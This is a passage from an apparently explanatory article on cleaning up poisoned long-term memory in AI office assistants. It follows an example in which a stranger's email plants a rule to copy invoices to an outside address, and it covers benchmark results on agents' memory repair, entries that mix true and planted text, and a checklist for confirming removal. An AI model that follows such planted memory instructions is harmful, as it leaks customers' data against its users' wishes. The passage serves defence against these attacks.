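| The repair did both | 56.1% |

Planted content most often failed to cause harm because the agent recalled it but didn't act on it. During repair, the larger problem was losing useful content. In 30.2% of poisoned cases, the agents removed the planted content but lost something useful, while in 6.4% they kept the useful content but failed to remove the planted content.

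The removal check compares the memory before and after the repair. It passes if the final memory no longer contains the planted content as something to follow. A repair can delete, correct or explicitly invalidate that content, but ranking it lower in searches is not enough. The preservation check passes only if every required useful item is still there in some form, so losing one item counts the same as losing them all. Wiping the whole memory would therefore fail this check, though it would pass the removal check.

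Neither check tests whether the agent behaves well after the repair. Chen and colleagues ran the harmful task and the repair on separate copies of the poisoned memory, so they never tested a repaired agent on the harmful task. They also note that preserved content may not be retrievable later, and that the checks don't cover caches they couldn't inspect.

The agents received a general request for a security check, with no hint about which entry was planted. They had to compare their memory with trusted files and fix only what they could confirm was unsafe. A company that has already traced the rule to Monday's note could give much more specific instructions, so it might do better than 56.1%.

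The results also vary a great deal between agents. These are the shares of poisoned cases in which the repair passed both checks with the same memory system, A-MEM:

| Model | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 87.6% | 21.2% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 89.4% | 48.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 93.3% | 24.0% |

The two agents connect to A-MEM through different software, and Chen and colleagues didn't isolate the cause of the gap. A language model judged both checks, and across the benchmark its verdicts matched two human reviewers' 90.6% and 91.8% of the time. Judging errors could explain small differences, but not a gap of 40 to 70 points. A company should therefore test how well its own assistant repairs its memory before relying on it.

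### Entries that mix true and planted content

Suppose Monday's note said that Hartley wants its invoices as PDF files, with a copy to the outside address. Deleting the note would lose a true preference, but keeping it would leave the stranger's rule in place. No automatic procedure in PurgeBench removed any of these mixed entries, short of destroying the memory. Deletion by source misses them because, in the benchmark, they come from trusted sources. *memorywire*'s recovery tool quarantines trusted entries that look like instructions for a person to review.

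The reviewer should first find out where the true part came from. If the employee typed it, the company can delete the whole note and save the preference again from the employee's message. Revocation and replay automates this. If the preference came only from the stranger's email, nobody has confirmed it, so the employee should check with Hartley before saving it again.

Munirathinam suggests, as future work, cutting only the planted words out of an entry. A person can do this by hand if the note is short. Asking a model to rewrite the note is riskier, because the model might keep the planted rule in different words, and the new version might look like the company's own text. The application can make entries that mix planted and genuine text less common by saving one fact per note, each with its own source.

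### Checking that the clean-up worked

A clean-up may have failed even if the harmful behaviour has stopped or a search no longer finds the planted text. *MAPLE-Guard* (2026), a defence for groups of agents that share memory, measures separately whether a planted entry reaches a model's prompt and whether it remains in storage. A filter can keep an entry out of every prompt without deleting it from storage, so the entry could take effect again if someone changes the filter.

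An ordinary search can also miss what remains. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes two benchmarks that test more than ordinary search. MemCut tests whether normal retrieval can recover deleted information, and whether a reader given the surviving items directly can recover it. After-DeleteBench compares agents that saw information and then deleted it with agents that never saw it, and tests whether the information can return to memory or come up in a later session. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026), a study of whether memory systems enforce revocation, cites earlier work that calls verified forgetting an open problem.

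To check whether the repaired assistant can still recall its useful notes, the company should compare it with a copy from before Monday, or with a list of facts that people have checked. Comparing it with Thursday's poisoned version may miss damage the attack had already done. In *MemoryDojo*'s tests, poisoning made three of five memory systems worse at recalling harmless history, even before any clean-up.

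For the office assistant, the company can consider the clean-up finished when it has done the following:

1. *Repeat the task that failed.* Ask the assistant to send Hartley's invoice, using a simulated email tool. A request for a draft may not trigger the rule.
2. *Use new sessions, and enough of them.* Hermes keeps the copy of its memory that it loaded at the start of a session, so a deleted note can remain in its prompt until the next one. If 20 independent sessions produce no copy to the stranger, the true rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). After 60 clean sessions, the limit is about 5%.
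3. *Vary the request.* Include other customers, other wordings and tasks that only touch on invoices.
4. *Search for paraphrases.* Look for the outside address, then for any statement about who receives invoices, in notes, procedures, summaries, indexes and the document store.
5. *Check other assistants.* Repeat the search and the invoice task for every colleague whose assistant read the billing guide or a finance ticket based on it.
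6. *Let the memory run.* Have a test copy of the assistant summarise mail, compact a long session and save new notes, then repeat the invoice task. This can reveal a source that would plant the rule again.
7. *Restore a backup in a test system.* Confirm that the application removes the planted entries again before the assistant can read them.
8. *Confirm that useful memory remains.* Ask about Hartley's PDF files and a sample of other facts, and check that the assistant uses them in its work as well as storing them.

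If the rule reappears, the company should quarantine the new copy and trace where it came from, because the investigators probably missed a source. If it comes back again and nobody can find the source, restoring a backup from before Monday is safer than deleting one note after another. Even after restoring the backup, the company should keep the stranger's email and the billing guide away from the assistant, because the assistant could learn the rule from them again.
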